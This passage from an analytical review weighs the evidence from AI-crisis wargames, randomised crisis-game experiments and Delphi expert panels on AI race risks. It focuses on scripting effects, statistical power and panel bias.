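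Exercises in Europe using the same format produced similar results. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for cyberattacks, and the players' government had funded its developer. The officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's possibly biased account of the risks. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting that the government had backed a product it had failed to control. An argument like this is hard to anticipate from an organisation chart, and it could delay a real response.

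The choice of players partly determines how closely the arguments resemble those of a real cabinet. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former US government officials, and 11 of them took part in the same session. The third session had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. The players in Societal Warfare included law students and academics as well as former officials. RAND wanted a wide range of participants because nobody knows which kind of experience will matter in an AGI crisis. Such a mix is a sensible way to collect ideas, but officials may not share a wish that came up in all four runs of Robot Insurgency.

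### The missing reply

Suppose a group playing Robot Insurgency blames China in the first turn and recommends mobilising in the Taiwan Strait. A week later in the story, it learns that China was innocent. A real Chinese government would have seen American forces approaching that week, and might have mobilised its own forces or attacked first. But RAND prepares the scenario in advance, so the second turn is still about the rogue AI, and the players do not have to deal with China's reaction to their decision.

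The exercises can therefore show that Americans would consider a dangerous first step, but not whether it would lead to war. They could make escalation look safer than it is, because no opponent retaliates, or more likely than it is, because no opponent offers a way to avoid it. In Two Moonshots, the players who wanted an understanding with China never found out whether China would accept one, or on what terms.

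The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has called for an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. CNAS (2026) also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China develops it first. A scripted exercise could show which agency would object and what evidence a president would demand, but the most important unknown is what China would do next. RAND studies interactions between rivals in separate games, including Tsunami and the newer Breakwater. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes Breakwater as a way to study preventive attacks on a competitor's AI programme.

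An exercise can also use software to respond to the players. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran one in which members of Congress from both parties played the US government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. This gives the players an opponent, but none of the operations it learned from took place in a race on the verge of AGI.

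### How much of the result is in the script

The main finding of Robot Insurgency is that the government needs to be able to attribute attacks quickly. This is unsurprising, because the designers withheld the attacker's identity, and their summary of the scenario lists how to respond to that uncertainty as the first decision of turn one. The more informative result is that the players wanted very different things from China depending on who was to blame.

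Cyber Surprise has a similar problem, because its script supplies the deadline behind the "use-it-or-lose-it" argument by stating that American access is disappearing. The players still had to decide whether to attack before the deadline, and many wanted to. In Societal Warfare, RAND reports that players concluded hostile narratives succeed because their targets already distrust the government and AI companies. The game contained no public to persuade, so this is the players' explanation of a fictional campaign and needs evidence from real campaigns.

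The split in Two Moonshots is harder to attribute to the script alone. The scenario made China's programme urgent, but after hearing the same two briefings, some players wanted to outrun China and others wanted to negotiate. This disagreement is one of the more credible findings of the series, although six runs with selected players cannot show how common each view is among officials.

Comparing scenarios helps a little in judging whether players' responses depend on the details of one story. One RAND report combines 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and one about energy geopolitics on the Korean Peninsula. If players in a cyber crisis and players in an energy crisis ask for the same capability, those details are less likely to be the reason. But every game in the series presents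 a future in which AGI has advanced faster than governance. Players who start from that premise will probably conclude that governments should prepare more, whichever story they are given.

The number of games can also make the evidence look more independent than it is. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games as well. Players in those games worried that adopting AI quickly enough to keep up with China could destabilise the United States. Both reports include the Business and Civil Society scenario and their dates overlap, so adding the two totals may count some games twice. For the economic report, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then reviewed the results, which is another step where a minority view could get lost.

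None of these exercises had a comparison group, and even runs of the same scenario were not identical. Smith and colleagues used what they had learned from earlier groups to make small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs and sharpen the discussion. The changes probably made later sessions more useful to the players, but could also have steered them towards issues the analysts already considered important.

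Smith and colleagues suggest that future players might be able to analyse and attribute the cyberattack rapidly. RAND could test whether faster attribution makes players less willing to confront China by giving this ability to some groups but not others and keeping the sessions otherwise the same. Faster attribution might instead make players more willing, since a group that is certain China was responsible has less reason to hold back.

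## Games run as controlled experiments

Several researchers have run crisis games as controlled experiments, as RAND would have to do to test the effect of faster attribution. The researchers randomly assign players to versions of a game that differ in one respect, such as what the players know about a rival's weapons, and compare what the groups do. If the groups' behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the difference between the versions is the likely cause.

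The comparison works best if the groups face the same events. In a free-play game, one group's opponent might offer talks while another's launches missiles, so the groups would be reacting to different crises. Experimental games therefore usually fix the rival's moves in advance, as in a 1.5-sided game, or leave the rival out. Many also have players choose from a menu of actions, such as economic sanctions, because these choices are easier to count than written strategies. Researchers need to run each version several times.

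Once four players have agreed on a plan, their views are no longer independent of each other. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) therefore treats each game as a single observation, although counting individual players would have given four times as many.

### A rival whose AI is known or unknown

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment on military AI that the think tank's Futures Lab ran in early 2023. All 29 players had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose treaty ally, Orange State, has a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons and could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. The countries are fictional so that players would rely less on their opinions of real ones such as China.

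CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups, which met in separate rooms. Both groups received the same briefing on the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives, which were to protect its ally without starting a wider war. One group also had an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The other group knew that Purple used AI but not how it fitted into Purple's decisions. Purple's moves followed a script that became more violent each round whatever the players did. The players did not know about the script.

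The first round was a crisis in which nobody had yet attacked. Each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, with six options of each kind (diplomatic, informational, military and economic) graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in their average severity. No player relied on military options alone. Both groups looked for ways to talk to Purple and wanted more surveillance of its forces, although some players worried that Purple's automated warning systems might misread this.

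The two groups had similar averages but made different choices. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level ten times, compared with four times in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to pick up even a weak signal. Players who lacked this information chose level 3 more often, 23 times compared with 14. CSIS interprets these mid-range choices as tests of what Purple could do and how determined it was.

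In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing about 20 Orange personnel and four military advisers from Green. Players chose a military response from the menu and decided which part of Purple's "battle network" to attack: the sensors, the communications, the data processing, the decision-making or the weapons. The groups' choices of target did not differ significantly, though their reasoning did. Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed confusing the software that advises its leaders, in order to slow the crisis. They were wary of hitting data hubs, which are often beside civilian power and telecommunications equipment. The other group preferred to destroy weapons, because that would limit Purple's ability to strike back regardless of how its leaders made decisions.

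Purple's third-round attack hit targets in Green itself, including early-warning radars, bomber airfields and ports that support submarines. Green lost a tenth of its air and naval forces, and Purple said it might use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. In both the second and third rounds, the players rated how likely their own response was to trigger nuclear escalation. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly, but their military responses in the third round did. Players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out, while those who did not know chose heavier conventional attacks and argued that Green had to "escalate to de-escalate".

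CSIS takes the first-round result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment cannot test that view, because both groups faced a rival with AI. A test would need a group whose rival had none, which CSIS suggests for future games. The game also didn't include a race to build better AI. Both states already had their systems in service, and no player had to decide whether to steal a model or cut back on safety tests to stay ahead. The study examines how states with military AI might fight, so it provides little evidence about whether a race to develop AI would lead to conflict.

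The script also made restraint fail every time, so a player who offered talks in the first round still faced missiles in the second. Both groups faced this, so it cannot explain the difference between them, but it probably made both more aggressive than they would have been against a rival who could accept an offer.

### How large an effect 29 players could reveal

A finding of "no significant difference" means little if the test would have missed most real differences. Suppose the groups had 14 and 15 players. A conventional test allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The smallest difference that meets both standards, measured in standard deviations, is approximately

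*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/14 + 1/15) ≈ 1.04

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent target. A correction for small samples raises the result to about 1.08.

This is a large difference. On the six-point scale of nuclear risk, 2 stands for a limited conventional confrontation and 3 for conventional strikes on nuclear forces. If the players' ratings had a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure), the average would have to move by a full point for the experiment to detect the change reliably. The experiment would detect a difference half as large only about a quarter of the time. Detecting that smaller difference 80 per cent of the time would take about 64 players in each group. So knowing about a rival's AI could have moderately affected the players' first response to the crisis without the experiment detecting it.

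This calculation still understates the detectable difference because it treats the players as independent. They discussed the crisis in shared rooms, where one persuasive player could have swayed the others. CSIS held two sessions, and if each session had two rooms, each room held about seven people. If we also assume a correlation of 0.2 between players in the same room, the detectable difference rises to about 1.6 standard deviations.

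The significant result in the third round should be read cautiously for a different reason, which is that CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups. If knowing about Purple's AI affected none of them, and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26. The players' explanations make the result more believable, since they said that hitting harder would make up for what they did not know. But it would be premature to base intelligence priorities or arms control on it, as CSIS begins to do, before someone repeats the experiment with more players.

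A small experiment can detect a very large effect. Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience for seven games, with one team in each. The teams acted as US military planners and had 30 minutes to propose a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, while the other three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died. All three teams in the crewed scenario recommended a military strike, and none of the drone teams did.

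Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical inference and relies mainly on what the teams said. But the count is still evidence that the type of aircraft mattered. If it had made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed version only once in 35 times. The discussions also suggest that it mattered. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a follow-up survey of 158 officers, respondents favoured stronger retaliation for a crewed aircraft than for a drone even when the pilot survived, so the deaths were not the only reason for the difference.

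This restraint does not necessarily make drones safer overall. In a talk described in the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argued that leaders start confrontations more readily when they can send machines. An experiment that begins after the drone has been shot down cannot measure that effect. It is also unclear how far the result extends to an AI race. Sabotaging a training run might kill nobody either, but a government could find losing its leading AI project much harder to tolerate than losing an ageing drone.

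Large samples do not guarantee a precise answer. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 games of SIGNAL, an online strategy game, to test whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a low explosive yield or produce an electromagnetic pulse, make nuclear use more likely. The 1,275 players were recruited partly through a university laboratory and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In each game, three players compete for territory and resources over five rounds, and two of them have nuclear weapons. Those two had only high-yield weapons in 209 games and also had tailored ones in the other 216. Unlike players in the CSIS study, SIGNAL's players face human opponents, but fixed rules settle the outcome of every move, so no facilitator can influence it.

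The tailored weapons made no significant difference. In a logistic regression, which estimates how a factor changes the odds of an event, their coefficient was 0.021 with a standard error of 0.218. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about −0.41 to 0.45, which means tailored weapons could have cut the odds of nuclear use by a third or raised them by more than half. In the same model, players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games without tailored weapons and, across that interval, in roughly 64 to 81 per cent of games with them. Reddie and Goldblum see limited support for the idea that tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely, but the games on their own give hardly any reason to expect an increase rather than a decrease.

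The scoring probably explains much of the 73 per cent rate, because it rewards players for finishing ahead of the others and includes no penalty for the human harm a nuclear strike would cause. The end-of-game effect that may encourage attacks in Intelligence Rising seems to matter less, although players knew that the fifth round was the last and that nobody could retaliate after it. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, their model still implied nuclear use in about 61 per cent of games without tailored weapons, and some of the fall from 73 per cent reflects having one fewer round.

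### Whether uncertainty makes players more aggressive

The third round of the CSIS study suggests that players act more forcefully when they do not understand a rival's technology. A much larger experiment found that uncertainty can also make them more careful. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on the International Crisis Wargame, in which 580 players formed 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial crisis with an equally strong rival. Some teams had a cyber exploit, a way to break into the rival's nuclear command system and stop it from launching. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four versions of the game, which differed in whether the team had an exploit and whether the rival had one against the team.

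The teams had no live opponent. They wrote a plan and chose from a list of sixteen actions, first after the rival had taken over a disputed region and then, in a separate scenario, after it had invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. In the invasion scenario, 21 per cent of the teams with an exploit and no vulnerability used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of those with both. No team without an exploit did, so the results did not fit the concern about crisis stability that a government might use its nuclear weapons while it still can because it fears losing control of them. Across all four versions, 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons. That is about ten teams at most, so a few different decisions would have changed these percentages considerably.

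Other evidence supports the pattern. In the milder scenario, no team used nuclear weapons, but about 40 per cent of the teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 28 per cent of those without. After the invasion, 43 teams planned counterforce attacks, which aim to disable the other side's nuclear weapons. Thirty-nine of those plans included the cyber exploit, and 19 of these combined it with other means, such as air strikes. Players whose own command system was vulnerable often said this held them back because they doubted their weapons would work.

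Some teams that were vulnerable to a cyberattack on their command system planned to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that such an attack could not disarm them. These arrangements make an accidental or mistaken launch more likely, even if nobody intends to strike first.

Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggressive plans to overconfidence, because players trusted the exploit more than they feared the vulnerability even though the handouts described the two in nearly identical terms. But one handout stated that the exploit had a high probability of success, while the other said that, according to intelligence, the rival believed it would succeed in using the vulnerability. The second wording gives a player somewhat more reason for doubt. The researchers had also made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, so that a finding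 of no effect would be convincing. Players who relied on it were partly believing what the designers had told them.

The results of the two experiments are compatible because their players were uncertain about different things. In the CSIS game, players did not know how Purple's AI influenced Purple's decisions, but heavier strikes could weaken Purple regardless. In the International Crisis Wargame, players with a vulnerability did not know whether their own nuclear weapons would work, which gave them a good reason not to start a nuclear war. The broader question of when cyber operations endanger nuclear stability is far from settled, and Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, describes current thinking about it as full of contradictory assumptions.

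The exploit is the more worrying case for an AI race, because a state's newest model might find a way into a rival's command system that no human hacker had found. Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise had a deadline for using their access, whereas players in the International Crisis Wargame were told in their handouts only that it was unclear how long the access would last. Even without a deadline, 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit, and 92 per cent of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability, used the exploit after the invasion.

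### What a menu leaves out

Closed menus make results like these easier to count, but choosing three options from 24 still allows 2,024 combinations, so CSIS had to reduce the players' choices to types and levels before comparing the groups. If players had written free-form plans, someone would first have had to decide which plans were alike and how severe each one was.

The drawback is that players can make only the moves that the designers thought of. In the CSIS discussions, players who were uncertain about Purple's AI wanted the two states to understand each other's systems better. In a free-play game, they could have proposed an exchange of information, and the people playing Purple could have accepted, refused or lied. In the experiment, any such proposal had to fit one of six diplomatic options, and Purple would attack whatever the players chose.

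The International Crisis Wargame gave teams more freedom because they also described their plans in their own words. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the invasion scenario, and many of them built their strategy around it, even though nobody had told them that such a weapon was available. Because these teams acted as though they had an exploit, comparing the teams with and without one probably understates how much an exploit changes behaviour.

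The list of options participants are given can even create an effect. Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people about tailored weapons, using scenarios that resembled situations in SIGNAL. According to their regression, the share of respondents who recommended nuclear use rose from about a third without tailored weapons to more than 60 per cent with them, a significant difference. But respondents could select as many options as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to select. When the researchers counted only each person's top recommendation, the difference was no longer significant. Ticking a nuclear option alongside several others is a much weaker commitment than spending resources on a strike in a game and risking one in return.

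Lin-Greenberg used a menu of five responses in his survey but let the teams in his games write their own plans. The drone teams proposed moving reconnaissance flights away from the border, escorting them with fighter jets and threatening sanctions at the United Nations. A menu might have recorded the escorts only as a "show of military force" and left out the change of route. But when teams write their own plans, a researcher has to judge whether escorting a drone is more escalatory than threatening sanctions, and another researcher might disagree.

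An experiment on the AI race itself would face the same choice. Researchers could test whether a guarantee of autonomy, which the facilitators of Intelligence Rising favour, would stop the bloc in second place from attacking the leader. They could make every team the runner-up and tell a random half that the leader had offered such a guarantee. Suppose that half the teams would attack without the guarantee and a quarter would attack with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 58 teams in each version, or some 580 people in teams of five. Schneider and colleagues needed two years and eleven locations to gather that many. The leader's moves would also have to follow a script, so the experiment could not test whether a real leader would offer a guarantee or keep it.

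## Delphi panels and expert surveys

Experts can answer questions that are too broad for any game, such as how likely an AI race is to end in disaster by 2030. In late 2025, a team based mainly at MIT put such questions to a Delphi panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks, including competition between AI developers or states. Alexander Saeri, the first author, had also worked on the analysis of Intelligence Rising.

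### Three rounds with 272 experts

The researchers recruited panellists through a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, through nominations from participants, through a published volunteer form, and through their own networks. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

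Panellists then chose which of the 24 risks they felt they knew enough about to rate, picking about eight on average. Sixty-eight chose "competitive dynamics", the study's term for the race, and 84 chose weapons and cyberattacks.

For each risk, a panellist considered the five years to September 2030 and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and fourteen economic sectors were, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with the risk. Each risk required 38 numbers, so someone who rated eight risks filled in about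 300.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the panellists saw histograms of everyone's ratings and the accompanying anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. The survey form was pre-filled with their earlier ratings, so panellists who were satisfied with them, or too tired to reconsider, could leave them unchanged.

Panellists saw a language model's summary above the comments. The summary on AI systems that pursue their own goals, for example, starts with the worried experts and ends with those who doubt that AI has goals. Panellists could open the full comments, but at least one explained a later rating by saying they agreed with a summary. Whoever drafts the feedback in a Delphi study can therefore influence the panel, much as a facilitator's account of events can influence players in a wargame.

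Of the panellists, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds. The published results give the final ratings but not how they changed between rounds. One panellist wrote that they had revised their scores for competitive dynamics after reading the other comments, having concluded that severe harms could result from companies cutting corners on safety or rushing into AI that improves itself. Another wrote of a different risk, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The researchers selected the published comments partly for clarity, so the comments don't show how common either reaction was.

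### What the panel expected from a race

To rank the risks, the researchers numbered the levels of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and weighted each level by the probability the expert had given it:

expected severity = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

The researchers then averaged the results across experts. Competitive dynamics came second in the published table only because of decimals the table doesn't show. Its rounded score of 3.49 is the same as the scores for weapons and cyberattacks and for dangerous capabilities, a category for AI systems whose abilities could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure. The three differ more clearly in their chance of catastrophe. The brackets in the table contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

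| Risk | Expected severity | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |

Two risks can have the same expected severity but very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose one expert divides the points equally between substantial and severe harm, which gives a score of 3.5 and no chance of catastrophe. Another expert gives the five levels, from least to most severe, 10, 10, 25, 30 and 25 points. The score is again 3.5, but this expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in four. The formula also treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to every other step, even though it can be the difference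 between a disaster that kills a thousand people and human extinction. The chance of catastrophe is the more useful figure for anyone worried about war, and competitive dynamics ranks last of the four by that measure.

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the risks isn't reliable. They also cover only the uncertainty from having asked these experts rather than similar ones, so they would be just as narrow if the whole field were wrong.

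Averages can also hide disagreement. If a fifth of the experts gave a race catastrophe a 60 per cent chance and the rest gave it slightly less than 6 per cent, the mean would still be about 16.6 per cent. This split is hypothetical, but Saeri and colleagues do report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. They set a consensus threshold for vulnerability and responsibility but not for severity, so the 16.6 per cent mean is not evidence that the panel agreed.

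The study's panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, states in its headline findings that these risks "carry" that probability. The paper itself more carefully describes the figures as a summary of expert beliefs, which may not match real-world frequencies.

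Readers also can't combine the 18 figures by treating the risks as independent. Even if each risk had only a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, this method would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because the panel never estimated the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some may be the same event. If a company rushed out a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, an expert could count the deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and governance failure.

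### Why the race looks easier to fix than weapons

The panel estimated that pragmatic mitigations would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about 10 percentage points, to 7 per cent, and the chance of one from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 points, to 12 per cent. These are relative reductions of about three-fifths and a little over two-fifths. Even with mitigations, the panel put all 24 risks above 5 per cent and five of them above 10 per cent.

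This apparently good news about the race may come mostly from the wording of the scenario, in which governments and organisations all make an effort. That leaves out the main obstacle in a race, which is that each side hesitates to slow down because the other might not. An expert could believe both that mitigations would work very well if everybody adopted them and that nobody will adopt them first.

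The fall to 7 per cent may also reflect panellists thinking about companies rather than countries. One panellist thought companies could quite easily make the race less intense, for instance by setting up a jointly owned insurer that policed its members' safety standards, but was "less certain about the situation at the international level". If other panellists also had companies in mind, the fall is little reason for reassurance about the United States and China.

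The size of the reductions is also somewhat doubtful. A panellist who rated a different risk noticed that their ratings differed by about 5 points between the two scenarios, and wondered how much of this came from a habit of choosing round numbers like 5 or 10. For the four risks whose reductions the paper states, the average fell by 8 to 10 points. Everyone also rated the two scenarios as a pair, so leaving the numbers unchanged would have meant believing that mitigations were useless or harmful.

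### What the questions meant to the people answering them

The study defines competitive dynamics as developers or "state-like actors" racing to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The harm in this definition comes from unsafe systems, so a missile strike on a rival's data centre does not fit it well, though an expert could still include one.

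Panellists understood "competitive dynamics" very differently. One discussed a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and blamed competition for creating products that tell users what they want to hear. Another compared AI companies with car and chemical manufacturers that sold products they knew to be dangerous. Two of the five published comments on this topic mention the international side of the race, in one sentence each. The 16.6 per cent therefore can't be used as an estimate of the risk of war over AI, and it is hard to say how much of it concerns states at all.

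"Catastrophic" was also hard to interpret, because it covered more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to society, such as the global collapse of democracy. These thresholds differ widely in severity. As one panellist pointed out, if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 a year each lose a year's work, the loss reaches $100 billion and counts as catastrophic, even if society as a whole is better off. Two experts could therefore give the same answer when one was thinking of layoffs and the other of nuclear war.

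It was also unclear whether the losses had to come from one event. Some panellists treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, since it adds up to $100 billion over five years. Ordinary fraud and cybercrime could then add up to a catastrophe without any single disaster. Another panellist asked whether to count all harm or only harm beyond what would have happened without AI. The researchers had tested the questionnaire on six experts, who thought aloud as they completed it, and then raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion in response. That left losses between those two figures without a category, and a limited attack on data centres could easily cause damage in that range.

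A second round can clear up some confusion of this kind, because panellists see from the comments that others have read the question differently. But if they don't notice, their answers may converge even though they still interpret the question differently.

### Who takes part and who leaves

About 45 per cent of the panellists who named their type of employer worked at universities. Twelve worked for governments and nine for companies developing the most advanced AI. Of those who gave a region, 79 per cent were from North America or Europe, and 17 people were from Asia. The panel is reasonable for judging which AI systems could do harm, but less suitable for judging how the Chinese government would react to an American breakthrough, or what a chief executive would do on learning that a competitor was three months ahead.

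Experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They tracked responses for two of their four recruitment channels, through which they invited 826 people. About 20 per cent took part. Suppose those who took part gave a race catastrophe an average chance of 16.6 per cent, while those who ignored the invitation would have said 5 per cent. The average for everyone invited would be

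0.2 × 16.6 + 0.8 × 5 ≈ 7.3 per cent.

Critics of Delphi often worry more about people who leave between rounds. If those who disagree with the majority get tired of defending themselves and quit, the panel will seem to converge even though nobody has changed their mind. Of the 272 panellists, 58 (21 per cent) did not finish. If the final average had come only from those who stayed, and those who left would also have said 5 per cent, the full panel's average would be about 14 per cent. Under the same assumption about dissent, the people who never started would affect the average much more than those who dropped out. We don't know what either group really thought.

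The choice of raters may also have affected the ranking. Only panellists who claimed knowledge of competitive dynamics rated its severity. When all 272 panellists could choose, from the 24 risks, up to three that worried them most, 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Competitive dynamics wasn't among the top five. The specialists may understand the danger better, or they may have specialised in it because they were already worried. The other panellists may also have seen the race as a cause of harm and preferred to choose the harms themselves.

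### Thirty experts on arms races and nuclear crises

Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) asked more directly about stability between rival states in *Negative Multiplicity*, a study from the University of Hamburg's peace research institute. In autumn 2021, thirty experts assessed twelve military technologies, including four uses of AI. They estimated how close each technology was to deployment in the United States, Russia and China, and how close it would be in 2030 and 2040. They also scored each technology's possible effects from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). Many questions came in pairs because the same technology could have opposite effects, such as lengthening and shortening the time leaders have to decide.

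The study defines arms race stability as the absence of incentives to build more or better nuclear weapons, and crisis stability as the absence of incentives to use them first. Under both definitions, a race to train the best AI model would matter only through its effect on nuclear forces.

The experts expected AI weapons, AI cyber operations and AI information warfare to weaken both kinds of stability. They expected AI for command, intelligence and surveillance to strengthen both, because better information could help leaders understand what is happening in a crisis. This was the only one of the twelve technologies they expected to make an arms race less likely. "Military AI" is therefore too broad a category for a survey question, since an expert could reasonably expect its uses to have opposite effects on stability.

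A total score can also produce strange results. Synthetic biology, which could be used to engineer new pathogens, was rated as strengthening crisis stability. The crisis questions covered disarming first strikes, nuclear command systems, the quality of information, the time available for decisions and changes to decision-makers' own abilities. None covered how a government would react to a biological attack during a crisis. The result probably reflects this choice of questions more than a belief that engineered pathogens would make crises more stable.

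In the Hamburg study, the researchers presented preliminary findings to the experts in four small groups in November 2021 and collected their comments. This was not a Delphi panel, as the group discussions were not anonymous and the researchers do not describe a second round of scoring.

All the experts who assessed AI cyber operations gave the same level of readiness for 2030, and again for 2040. Conformity between rounds can't have caused this agreement, because the experts scored the technologies only once. For almost all the technologies, they disagreed more about the present, 2021, than about the future. This probably reflects the scale rather than better knowledge of the future. The scale stopped at nine, for a system proven in operation, so forecasts that reached the top couldn't differ. Favaro and colleagues also suspect that naming 2040 as the end point encouraged the experts to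 expect everything to be ready by then.

Favaro and colleagues treat the expected similarity between the three countries, together with their political rivalry, as evidence that an arms race is already under way. The experts did name competition between great powers as the main driver of future research. But three countries could also develop the same technologies at the same speed because their researchers read the same scientific papers. All thirty experts were based in Western Europe or North America, so the forecasts for Russia and China show how experts in rival countries see them. These forecasts are still useful because an American government will act on what its own experts believe about China, whether or not those experts are right.

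### Sackman's critique and the replies

Sackman had raised many of these problems in 1974. He doubted that Delphi forecasts were accurate and concluded that the method fell short of the professional standards psychologists apply to tests and questionnaires. He objected to vague questions and loose criteria for who counts as an expert. He also saw anonymity as a weakness, because people who never have to defend an answer in public may give a hasty one.

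Two replies to Sackman appeared in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt, in *Scientific Inquiry or Political Critique?*, agreed that researchers had run many Delphi studies badly but argued that this did not discredit the method. Joseph Coates's *In Defense of Delphi* argued that Sackman had missed the point. Coates saw Delphi as a last resort for complex problems that nobody can model adequately, and thought people should use it to improve their judgement rather than to establish facts.

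Goldschmidt's distinction is fair, and the MIT study avoids several of the faults Sackman described. The researchers tested their questions, published their criteria for expertise and made their data public. Some of the remaining flaws are easy to fix. For example, the main text requires more than 60 per cent of experts to choose the median rating for a consensus, while the supplement requires more than 50 per cent.

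Answering Sackman's suspicion that group suggestion produces the agreement would take more work. Anonymous panellists don't have to face a loud colleague, but they can still see from a histogram where the majority is. Someone unsure whether the right answer is 5 or 20 per cent may reasonably move towards the others, who might know something. If everyone reasons this way, the panel can settle on a number that few members have independent grounds for. The MIT team could have tested for this with a control group like the one in Dalkey's experiment.

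Coates's defence suits an open question such as how a race might turn violent, which nobody can model reliably. It does less to justify a figure such as 16.6 per cent, which most readers will take for a measurement. On his view, the best part of the MIT study may be the comments, where experts explain their fears and why they disagree.

### A panel that looked for disagreement

A policy Delphi is a version of the method that tries to bring out conflicting views rather than reduce them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used one in 2024 to study the future of AI regulation in Europe (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They note that most earlier Delphi studies of AI concerned particular sectors, such as health care and education, and that hardly any dealt with AI governance.

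The researchers invited 203 experts. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. To widen the range of opinion, the researchers admitted new experts in the second round, bringing the total to 29. For the same reason, they did not share detailed first-round results or ask anyone to revise an answer. They used the first round to write better questions for the second and mentioned some general findings in it. The second round was therefore closer to a follow-up survey than to the revision stage of the MIT study.

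This design removes much of the pressure to conform, but it also makes changes between rounds hard to interpret. If the second panel had been more hopeful than the first, that could have been because experts changed their minds or because different experts answered. Ojanen and colleagues saw no systematic difference between newcomers and returning members in the second round, but with seven people in one group and twelve in the other, they could have missed quite a large one.

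For many questions in the first round, the experts rated both how likely a development was and how desirable. They wanted more participation by citizens, for example, but thought it less likely to happen. The distinction would help in studying an arms race. An expert who strongly wants the United States and China to agree on limits may overstate the chance that they will, and asking for both ratings lets the expert express that hope separately from the forecast.

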